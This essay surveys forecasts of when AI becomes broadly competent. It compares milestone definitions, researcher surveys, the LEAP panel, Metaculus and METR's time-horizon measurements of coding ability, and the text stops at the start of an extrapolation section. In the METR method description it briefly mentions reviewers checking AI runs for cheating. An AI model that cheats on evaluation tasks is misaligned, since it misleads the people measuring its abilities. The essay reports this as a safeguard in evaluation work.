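# Forecasting when AI will be competent across many fields, and whether software engineering comes first

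## What do forecasts of broadly competent AI predict, and how are they stated?

A forecast of broadly competent AI estimates when AI systems will perform at or above skilled human level across most kinds of cognitive work. It usually gives probabilities by date, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. AI researchers, professional forecasters, company staff and bettors on prediction markets all make such forecasts, and their central dates range from the late 2020s to the next century. This spread partly reflects real disagreement about AI, but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that it also arises because people are forecasting different events.

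In many of the more detailed forecasts, the forecaster estimates when AI will automate software engineering, then adds an estimate of the time from there to broad competence. For example, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer simulation by a small forecasting group, predicts a date for automated coding, then simulates automated AI research up to the point where AI matches top experts in nearly everything.

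### Benchmarks, training by reward and software engineering

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets researchers compare AI systems with each other, and with people, over time. Much of the evidence in AI forecasting consists of benchmark scores, which need careful handling. Sarma and colleagues report that AI systems often reach the ceiling of a leading benchmark within two years of its release, and that test questions leak into companies' training data. Scores also depend on the testing set-up. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives an example from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules the AI has to work out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

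In reinforcement learning, an AI attempts a task, a scorer (a person, another AI or an ordinary program) marks the result, and the training procedure adjusts the AI's internal numbers to make behaviour like the high-scoring attempts more likely. Because training repeats this cycle a vast number of times, it works most easily where marking is quick, cheap and automatic. Writing software that must pass a set of tests is a checkable task in this sense, unlike devising a ten-year business strategy. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks that a large expansion of reinforcement learning since 2024 plausibly explains why scores on several benchmarks began to climb faster around then.

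Writing code is only part of software engineering. Engineers also find out what users need, choose a design, review each other's changes, look for bugs, release the product and keep it running. An AI could write all of a company's code while people still did most of the rest, so it matters which one a forecaster means. The AI Futures Project's wording has shifted between them. Its 2025 post describes an AI that replaces a company's coding staff. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) refers to software engineers and software engineering, which is a more demanding standard if read literally.

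### The milestones

Broadly competent AI is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but the term has no settled meaning. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gives the common definition as a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of GPT-6 Astra that he thought "we're there". The AGI Society observed that neither statement came with a definition or a test.

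Careful forecasters define the milestones they predict precisely. The AI Futures Project uses a series of milestones, the lowest of which is the Automated Coder (AC). Kokotajlo and colleagues describe it as the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Under the model's more precise definition, an AI is an AC if a present-day AI company could remove all its human coders, give the AI 5% of its computing resources, and have the company's project move as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.

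The next milestone, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), adds research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. A SAR must qualify as an AC and, using 1% of the company's compute, match the research taste of a staff whose members are all as good as the company's best researcher. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists at nearly all cognitive work. To pass the model's test, it must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the same milestone as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which is a stricter requirement if read literally.

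The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), asked 2,778 of them about two other milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) concerns tasks, and full automation of labour (FAOL) concerns occupations. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters, has its own definition of AGI, set out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term "minimal AGI". The technology site The Decoder, in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, summarises it as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg reserves "full AGI" for the whole range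 of human cognition, including feats such as new scientific theories, and expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.

| Milestone | Which tasks count | How good the AI must be | Does cost count? | Physical work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AC | Coding at a leading AI company | As productive alone as the human coders without AI | Yes: 5% of the company's compute | No |
| SAR | AI research at such a company, including its coding | Equal to a staff made up of top researchers | Yes: 1% of compute for research taste, 5% for coding | No |
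| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, tested as 95% of US remote jobs | At least equal to top human experts | Loosely: half of US AI compute must suffice for any tenth of those jobs | No |
| HLMI | Every task, unless being human is itself the advantage (as for a juror) | Better than human workers | Yes: cheaper than human workers | Yes |
| FAOL | Every occupation, with the same exception | Better than human workers | Yes: cheaper than human workers | Yes |
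| LEAP's AGI | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile in 2025 | Yes: at most five times the cost of human labour | No |
| Minimal AGI | Cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | Equal to a typical person | Not stated | No |

These definitions differ enough to move a forecast date by decades. A machine that could do every desk job but could not wire a house would meet the definition of TED-AI but not of HLMI. Papers also define HLMI differently. Sarma and colleagues, following an older survey, define it as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Both "most" and "typical" make this definition less demanding than the one Grace and colleagues use.

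Critics have objected to some of these definitions. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus quotes Legg as defining AGI by typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus calls this a subtle redefinition that moves the goalposts from the meaning he and Legg had publicly discussed a year earlier. A reader of the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update objected to the AC milestone because no company has to choose between all its engineers and all its AI. The reader could not tell whether the milestone meant that losing the engineers would be a catastrophe, a big setback or no loss at all. The project acknowledged the weaknesses in its reply and asked for a better idea, since the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse. Another reader thought "virtually all" was useless without a number. The model uses 95%, but it doesn't specify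 which jobs make up the other 5%.

### Reading a probability forecast

A full forecast of a milestone gives, for every date, the probability that the milestone arrives on or before that date. This probability is cumulative, so it can only rise or stay level as the date gets later. If a forecaster gives 20% by 2028 and 50% by 2031, the chance that the milestone arrives between those dates is 30%.

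The median of a forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. A forecaster with a median of 2031 may still think the event quite unlikely to happen in any particular year, including 2031. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the 10% point for automated coding in mid-2027, the median in mid-2032 and the 90% point in 2085. Lifland has since moved to much earlier dates, but forecasts typically have this shape, with the 10% point a few years before the median and the 90% point decades after it.

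With a lopsided distribution like that, the single most likely year (the mode) usually falls before the median. This difference led many readers to misunderstand *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They took the title for the date the authors expected. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. For a superhuman coder, a milestone somewhat stronger than AC, Kokotajlo's median had been 2028 and Lifland's 2030.

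Forecasts also depend on assumptions. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A conditional forecast can give a much higher probability than the forecaster's overall estimate. Suppose someone gives broadly competent AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows AI development and a 20% chance if somebody does, and puts the chance of a slowdown at one in three. The overall probability is then two thirds of 60% plus one third of 20%, or about 47%.

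Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project was unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns. Its earlier documentation implied that they did, but some authors had explicitly assumed there would be none. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) stated that their forecasts now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone comparing their older and newer forecasts has to allow for this difference in assumptions.

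LEAP's forecast has a different kind of condition, that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert puts the chance of that at 80% and, if it happens, gives 2050 as the year for AGI. Multiplying 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median year gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. This is approximate because each figure is a separate median across the panel. The forecast counts AGI as having arrived only when more than half of the panelists agree that it exists. An earlier LEAP question asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the world resembled a scenario of rapid progress, and the average answer was 23%. The institute presented this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the wording after readers objected in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement. A forecaster could be certain that 23% of the panel would say so and still think the scenario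 very unlikely.

### Capability and adoption

An AI system may be able to do a job for years before many employers use it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on productivity, employment or security. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to appear. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), so this precedent may overstate the delay.

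The milestones in the table all concern capability, but they differ in when they count it as reached. FAOL arrives once machines *could* be built to do every occupation. SAR and TED-AI require an actual system. LEAP requires one that is commercially available, so a model that a company keeps for internal use would not count, however capable it was. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by a writer who follows AI closely, lists other events that people have in mind when they talk about "timelines", including physical effects on the world and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

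Even careful readers sometimes confuse capability with adoption. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both FAOL and HLMI. But Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their respondents read it the same way.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults and staff of the AI company Anthropic. The staff expected far faster AI progress. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link between the two beliefs was very similar. This suggests that the groups' disagreement about AI's economic effects is more about capability than adoption.

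### What follows from the definitions about the order

Suppose that broad competence includes software engineering. Then AI cannot reach broad competence while it still falls short in software engineering, and every possible future in which broad competence has arrived by some date is also one in which automated coding has arrived by that date. So for every date t:

P(T(broad) ≤ t) ≤ P(T(coding) ≤ t)

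Broad competence includes coding, so the median forecast for broad competence can be no earlier than the median for automated coding. In this weak sense, "coding comes first" is true by definition and gives almost no information about the order in which AI will master skills. The same is true of accounting, translation, or any other skill that broad competence includes. The claim would hold even if software engineering were the last skill AI mastered and broad competence arrived the same day.

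The claim with some content concerns the time in between:

T(broad) = T(coding) + gap, where the gap is at least zero

People who accept the formula can still disagree about the gap. They may put it at months if they expect an AI that automates coding to help build its successors, or at decades if they think coding is unusually easy for AI to learn.

Two medians aren't enough to turn the formula into a forecast, because the date of automated coding and the length of the gap may depend on each other. Suppose automated coding is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2034, and the gap is equally likely to be one year or five. If the two are independent, the probability of broad competence by 2030 is 25%. If an early date always goes with a short gap, it is 50%, and if an early date always goes with a long gap, it is zero. The AI Futures Model links early dates with short gaps. Kokotajlo has doubts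 about this link, because if automated coding arrives late, far more compute will already exist, which might make the remaining steps very quick.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead used the formula directly. Each run of the simulation produced a date for AC, and Halstead set the maximum gap between AC and TED-AI to two years, five years, ten years or no limit, each equally likely. The maximums account for faster growth in chip production, which the model leaves out. Each run also had a 25% chance of a minimum gap of six months, to allow for delays that an idealised model misses.

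The inequality holds only where one milestone contains the other. SAR contains AC because the AI Futures Project defined it that way, but TED-AI does not strictly contain AC. AC depends on which of two workforces a company would choose, and cost affects that choice. An AI could equal the best engineers and still need more than 5% of a company's compute to do its coding, while the TED-AI test allows half the country's AI compute for a tenth of remote jobs. Software engineering at a leading AI company might also fall within the 5% of jobs that TED-AI may leave out. Conversely, a company might prefer a million fast, cheap AI coders to its engineers even if the engineers were still better at some parts of the work. LEAP's definition leaves similar gaps, since it allows AI to cost five times as much as a human and exempts a tenth of the tasks in each occupation.

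These exceptions look far-fetched for TED-AI. But minimal AGI is measured against a typical person, who cannot do a software engineer's job, so the definitions allow it to arrive well before automated coding or well after it.

Forecasts for two milestones can contradict the order that their definitions imply. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), then they can presumably do every occupation, so full automation of labor (FAOL) should come no later than HLMI, or at most very shortly after. Yet the aggregate forecast in the survey by Grace and colleagues reaches 50% for FAOL about 70 years later than for HLMI, and their two previous surveys showed a similar gap. They do not know the cause. Respondents may have confused feasibility with adoption. The FAOL question also came after questions about particular occupations, such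 as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about concrete jobs may have made respondents more cautious.

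## What do surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms say?

Researchers have surveyed AI experts about human-level machines since at least 2009. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that used the older, less demanding definition of high-level machine intelligence. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that it would be developed around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

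### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which puts nearly the same questions to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. The 2022 round drew 738 respondents from two machine-learning conferences, and the 2023 round drew 2,778 from six venues. Grace and colleagues give these dates for an even chance of HLMI (the milestone for tasks) and FAOL (the one for occupations):

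| Round | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2023 forecast also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037.

Each of these dates is the year in which the respondents' average probability reaches 50%, not the date that the median respondent gave. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave its probability within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. People who answer "never" therefore lower the average at every date. If one respondent in ten thought HLMI was impossible, the other nine would have to average about 56% before the aggregate reached 50%. AI Impacts, in *How should we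 analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reported that using the median of the curves instead would change the result a lot, but had very low confidence that this would be an improvement. It was far more confident that the team should show the range of responses along with the aggregate.

The form of the question affects the forecast at least as much as the year of the survey. In 2023, answers from respondents who named years for fixed probabilities implied an even chance of HLMI by 2040, while answers from those who gave probabilities for fixed periods implied 2057. The 2016 and 2022 rounds showed the same effect. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

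The even-chance date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which were about fourteen months apart. The wider sample doesn't seem to be the reason, since respondents from the two original conferences answered much as the full sample did. But for the 32 tasks in both rounds, the even-chance date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Part of this contrast is arithmetic, because a task expected in five years can't move 13 years earlier. The comparison with 2016 is harder to explain this way, because 15 of the 18 tasks from that round had moved later while HLMI had moved 14 years earlier. Respondents don't seem to base their HLMI dates on their expectations for particular tasks.

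AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 researchers took part. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

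### Two questions about nearly the same machine

HLMI and FAOL describe nearly the same capability, yet respondents' 2023 forecasts for them are about 70 years apart. Besides possibly confusing feasibility with adoption, respondents may have read the two questions differently in other ways, Grace and colleagues suggest. Only the HLMI question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They may also have thought of physical work when asked about occupations (FAOL) but not when asked about tasks (HLMI).

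Neither physical difficulty nor disruption seems large enough to explain the delay until 2116. Respondents to the same survey gave an even chance that AI could install the electrical wiring in a new house by about 2040, so physical difficulty alone doesn't explain the later date. Disruption could explain it only if respondents thought a very long disruption was likely.

The order of the questions looks like a more promising explanation. Between the questions about four specific jobs and the one about FAOL, respondents named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and gave a date for it. So they came to the FAOL question with that occupation in mind, and FAOL cannot arrive before it can be automated. Someone answering the HLMI question might just picture a very capable machine, without looking for a task it couldn't do. On this reading, respondents paid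 more attention to the word "all" when answering the FAOL question, and the HLMI answers better reflect how fast respondents think AI is improving in general.

A third estimate is close to the HLMI date. The survey asked respondents how far their own area of AI had progressed toward human-level performance since they started working in it. If each area kept up the same pace, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the HLMI date, because the areas AI researchers work on are not a representative sample of human jobs.

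AI Impacts' reanalysis recommended, with moderate confidence, combining the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz put the 2023 results under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". Quoting 2047 as the date AI researchers expect ignores the answers they gave when AI Impacts asked about jobs (FAOL) instead of tasks (HLMI).

### Single tasks and jobs

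The 2023 round also asked about 39 separate tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year, and each task drew around 250 estimates. Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave most of the tasks at least an even chance within ten years. Here are some of the dates, with tasks close to software engineering and AI research first:

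| Task, without human help | Even chance (2023 round) |
| --- | --- |
| Build a website that handles payments, from a specification | By 2028 |
| Download an open language model and improve it by further training | By 2028 |
| Replicate a published machine-learning study | About 2035 |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a publishable paper | About 2042 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | About 2040 |
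| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | About 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | About 2050 |

The last date is hard to reconcile with the same survey's date of 2047 for HLMI. A machine that does every task better than people must be better at mathematics than any of them. Such a machine could still fail on a problem that no human has solved, but it would be odd to expect that.

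When asked about individual tasks, respondents expected AI to do many kinds of bounded tasks before open-ended research, and coding didn't stand out much from the others. They expected AI to build a complete payments website decades before HLMI, and to find and patch security flaws in widely used open-source software within ten years. They had similar expectations for folding laundry, writing a bestselling novel and producing a new song that could pass for a famous artist's.

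The answers about occupations, by contrast, cast doubt on the idea that software engineering will obviously go first. When respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last that AI could fully automate, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and the arts, sports and media (39). But that category groups software developers with mathematicians and data scientists, and 91 answers are few compared with the 774 people who gave a date for FAOL. Respondents may also know the difficult parts of their own work better than the difficult parts of surgery or management.

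These two sets of answers can both be right if writing a program to a specification is much easier for AI than doing a software engineer's whole job. But the survey didn't ask when "software engineer" would become automatable, so it can't show where that job falls in the order. The closest occupation it included was "AI researcher", the only one of the four named occupations whose forecast date moved earlier between the 2016 round and the later ones. That date was still later than the dates for truck driver and retail salesperson.

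### What the LEAP panel expects

LEAP asks the same people new questions every month and compares the answers of experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in predicting world events) with those of the general public. In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a median year of 2050 if AGI does arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, on the same condition, the experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

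Multiplying each conditional figure by 80% gives the overall forecast:

- by 2039: 80% × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 80% × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 80% × 75% = 60%

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The 62.5% figure is halfway between the answers for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median falls in the late 2050s. The institute left the condition out of its headline and gave 2050 as the median forecast. A footnote to the same post describes AGI as exceeding top human performance on most non-physical work, but the question set the threshold at the 90th percentile of professionals.

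Multiplying the medians gives only an approximate result, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 95%, 80% and 40% for AGI before 2100, and their conditional probabilities for 2050 are 10%, 50% and 90% in some order. Whatever the order, the medians are 80% and 50%, whose product is 40%. If the conditional answers are 50%, 90% and 10% respectively, the experts' overall probabilities for 2050 are 47.5%, 72% and 4%, with a median of 47.5%. If they are 10%, 90% and 50%, the overall probabilities are 9.5%, 72% and 20%, with a median of 20%. Calculating the exact median requires each panelist's pair of answers.

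LEAP's definition of AGI should be easier to meet than HLMI, since it excludes physical work and allows the AI to cost more than human labour. The panel also answered two and a half years after the 2023 survey, and AI improved a great deal in that time. Yet the panel's overall median is about a decade later. The two surveys had different respondents and combined their answers differently. LEAP also asked directly how likely it was that AGI would not arrive this century, which may have led panelists to take that possibility more seriously.

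The panel's use of votes may also push its dates later. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks most of the panel will take five more years to agree that it exists, should answer 2045.

The institute's earlier error also involved votes. It published the share of panelists expected to choose the rapid-progress scenario, 23%, as the scenario's probability. A commenter called titotal was among the critics, and the institute corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP*. The share and the probability would be equal if panelists were sure to agree on whether rapid progress had happened, because a 23% chance that they all choose the scenario gives an expected share of 23%. If panelists are likely to disagree, the expected share can be far from the probability. The AGI question avoids this mistake by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

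In Wave 8, panelists also predicted when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave an even chance by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The experts' date is about 20 years before their conditional date for AGI, and further still before their overall one. This suggests that most of the panel doesn't expect success in software to lead quickly to success everywhere else. But the gap doesn't measure the time between automated coding and broad competence, because an AI that fails at one such task in five would be well short of replacing a company's engineers.

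### Forecasts about AI research

The case for a short gap depends on AI speeding up the research that improves AI. LEAP's Wave 4, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, was about this mechanism, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives no date for the automation of AI research. It provides indirect evidence, such as forecasts of the top score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The panel was divided, and a quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030.

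In Wave 4, the median expert also expected the market value per employee of top AI companies to rise from $14.2 million in late 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040. A company that no longer needed human engineers might show a much larger rise. The same experts gave an even chance that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. That seems unlikely unless AI did most of the work, including writing the software. Perhaps the median expert thinks a few unusual start-ups will run almost entirely on AI while the large companies change slowly.

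Two other surveys asked about the speed-up directly. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose, but only to 18%, for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

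The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave answers that are harder to reconcile. Grace and colleagues presented them with an argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent thought the argument about as likely as not to be broadly correct. But the median chance of dramatically faster technological progress was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty years. For AI vastly better than humans at every profession, the figures were 10% and 60%. A respondent who expected a speed-up in the fourth or fifth year after HLMI could give all of these answers consistently, but the median respondent did not expect one within two years.

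### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts and build up a record of accuracy. One of its long-running questions asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. To count, a single system has to meet four conditions:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who are trying to catch it out can't tell it from a person.
- It scores highly on exam questions in a wide range of subjects.
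- It solves at least 90% of a set of programming problems of the kind used in job interviews.
- With suitable robotic hardware, it assembles a complicated model car from written instructions.

Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast on this question fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 by January 2025. They also cite a median of 2043, published in 2023 by Samotsvety, a group of expert forecasters. According to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets had central estimates in the 2030s in early 2026.

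The Metaculus median of 2031 is far earlier than LEAP's, even though the Metaculus question includes robotics and LEAP's doesn't. The criteria probably explain part of the gap. Metaculus uses a short list of tests that developers can aim at, and an AI might pass them all without being able to do 90% of the work of an auditor or a hospital administrator. LEAP's question requires that level in every mainly non-physical occupation. One of the four Metaculus conditions is programming, but it tests interview problems, and solving those is a small part of an engineer's job. We therefore can't tell from the Metaculus question whether its forecasters expect software engineering to come first.

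Metaculus users also differ from survey respondents in that they choose which questions to answer, and someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to spend time on a question about it. But they can revise their forecasts whenever they like, and Metaculus scores them once the outcome is known, which gives them a reason to be careful that respondents to an anonymous survey don't have.

### Who answers, and how quickly the answers go out of date

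About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who weren't worried about AI risks might not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. This concern is reasonable, and the team had taken steps to address it. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. It offered $50 for a survey that the team expected to take about 16 minutes. In an earlier pilot, payment had clearly raised the response rate. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts and worriers can't have made up much of the sample. Grace argues in *FAQ* that the method is much stronger than usual for surveys of AI researchers, and points to a larger survey with a 4% response rate.

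The same 7.6% is also a reason to discount the answers, because most of these respondents were experts on AI who hadn't spent long on the question. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that subject experts have often forecast badly, and they take the large effects of wording as further evidence against the accuracy of their own results.

They also compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents. People in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to respond. The most advanced AI systems come from companies, so the survey may underrepresent people who work with them before release. It isn't clear which way this biases the forecast dates, since time in the field and citation count had no significant effect on forecasts of HLMI. Place of study did have a significant effect, with people who had undergraduate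 degrees from Asia expecting HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Researchers in Asia were also slightly less likely to respond.

A panel such as LEAP has a different advantage, because it goes back to the same people and a change in its results can't come from a change in who answered. In Wave 8, LEAP repeated a question from mid-2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These are small shifts for nine months of rapid progress, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. LEAP also collects written reasons for the forecasts, and its short-term questions will eventually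 show which panelists are worth listening to on the long-term ones.

Large surveys are out of date by the time their organisers publish them. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still cited the October 2023 answers as the most recent from a large expert survey, and the December 2024 round took almost two years to appear. Panels are quicker, but AI progress can still overtake their forecasts. While Wave 8 was still open, one AI model reached a time horizon (the length of software task it completes 80% of the time) that the median panelist had not expected until around the end of the year.

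More recent answers would still leave a wide spread. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. That uncertainty would remain even if the experts settled all their disagreements.

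## How do forecasters get from measured coding ability to a date?

Some forecasters pick a measure of AI ability that has been growing steadily, decide what value would amount to automated coding, and calculate when the trend will reach it. They have most often used METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the disagreement is about the inputs.

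### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts (a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less than usual).
2. METR runs the AI on the same tasks, six times each, with software that lets it use tools. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
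3. METR fits a curve that gives the AI's chance of success at each length of task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a checkable result.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as:

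log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the length of the task and p is the chance of success. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, which are 1 at 50% and 4 at 80%. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's finding that GPT-5 succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of 25 minutes. For one curve to pass through both points, GPT-5's odds of success must fall by about 43% each time the task doubles in length.

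A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AIs usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. An AI's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR takes its times from people who are new to each project, like a freelancer or a recent hire, so an engineer who already knew the code might need much less than two hours for a two-hour task.

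The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% horizon. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't follow the data closely at both ends. METR (2026) acknowledged that, as a result, if an AI improves on long tasks that it usually fails, the curve gets flatter and the 80% horizon can go down, even though the AI hasn't become worse at anything.

### From the first suite to 27 hours

METR's first suite, released in March 2025, had 170 tasks. The horizon of the best models on that suite had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

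The long-run trend stayed the same, but recent growth looked faster:

| Models released | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with the old figures for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The trend got steeper because the new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. So the choice of tasks alone can change the measured rate of progress by about a fifth.

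This suite also soon became too easy to measure the best AIs precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about a year of progress at recent rates. Details of the analysis also began to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, its horizon estimates fell by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

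*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons doubled about every 3.6 months. The models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

### Extrapolating from 27 hours

If the doubling time stays constant, the wait for any longer horizon is:

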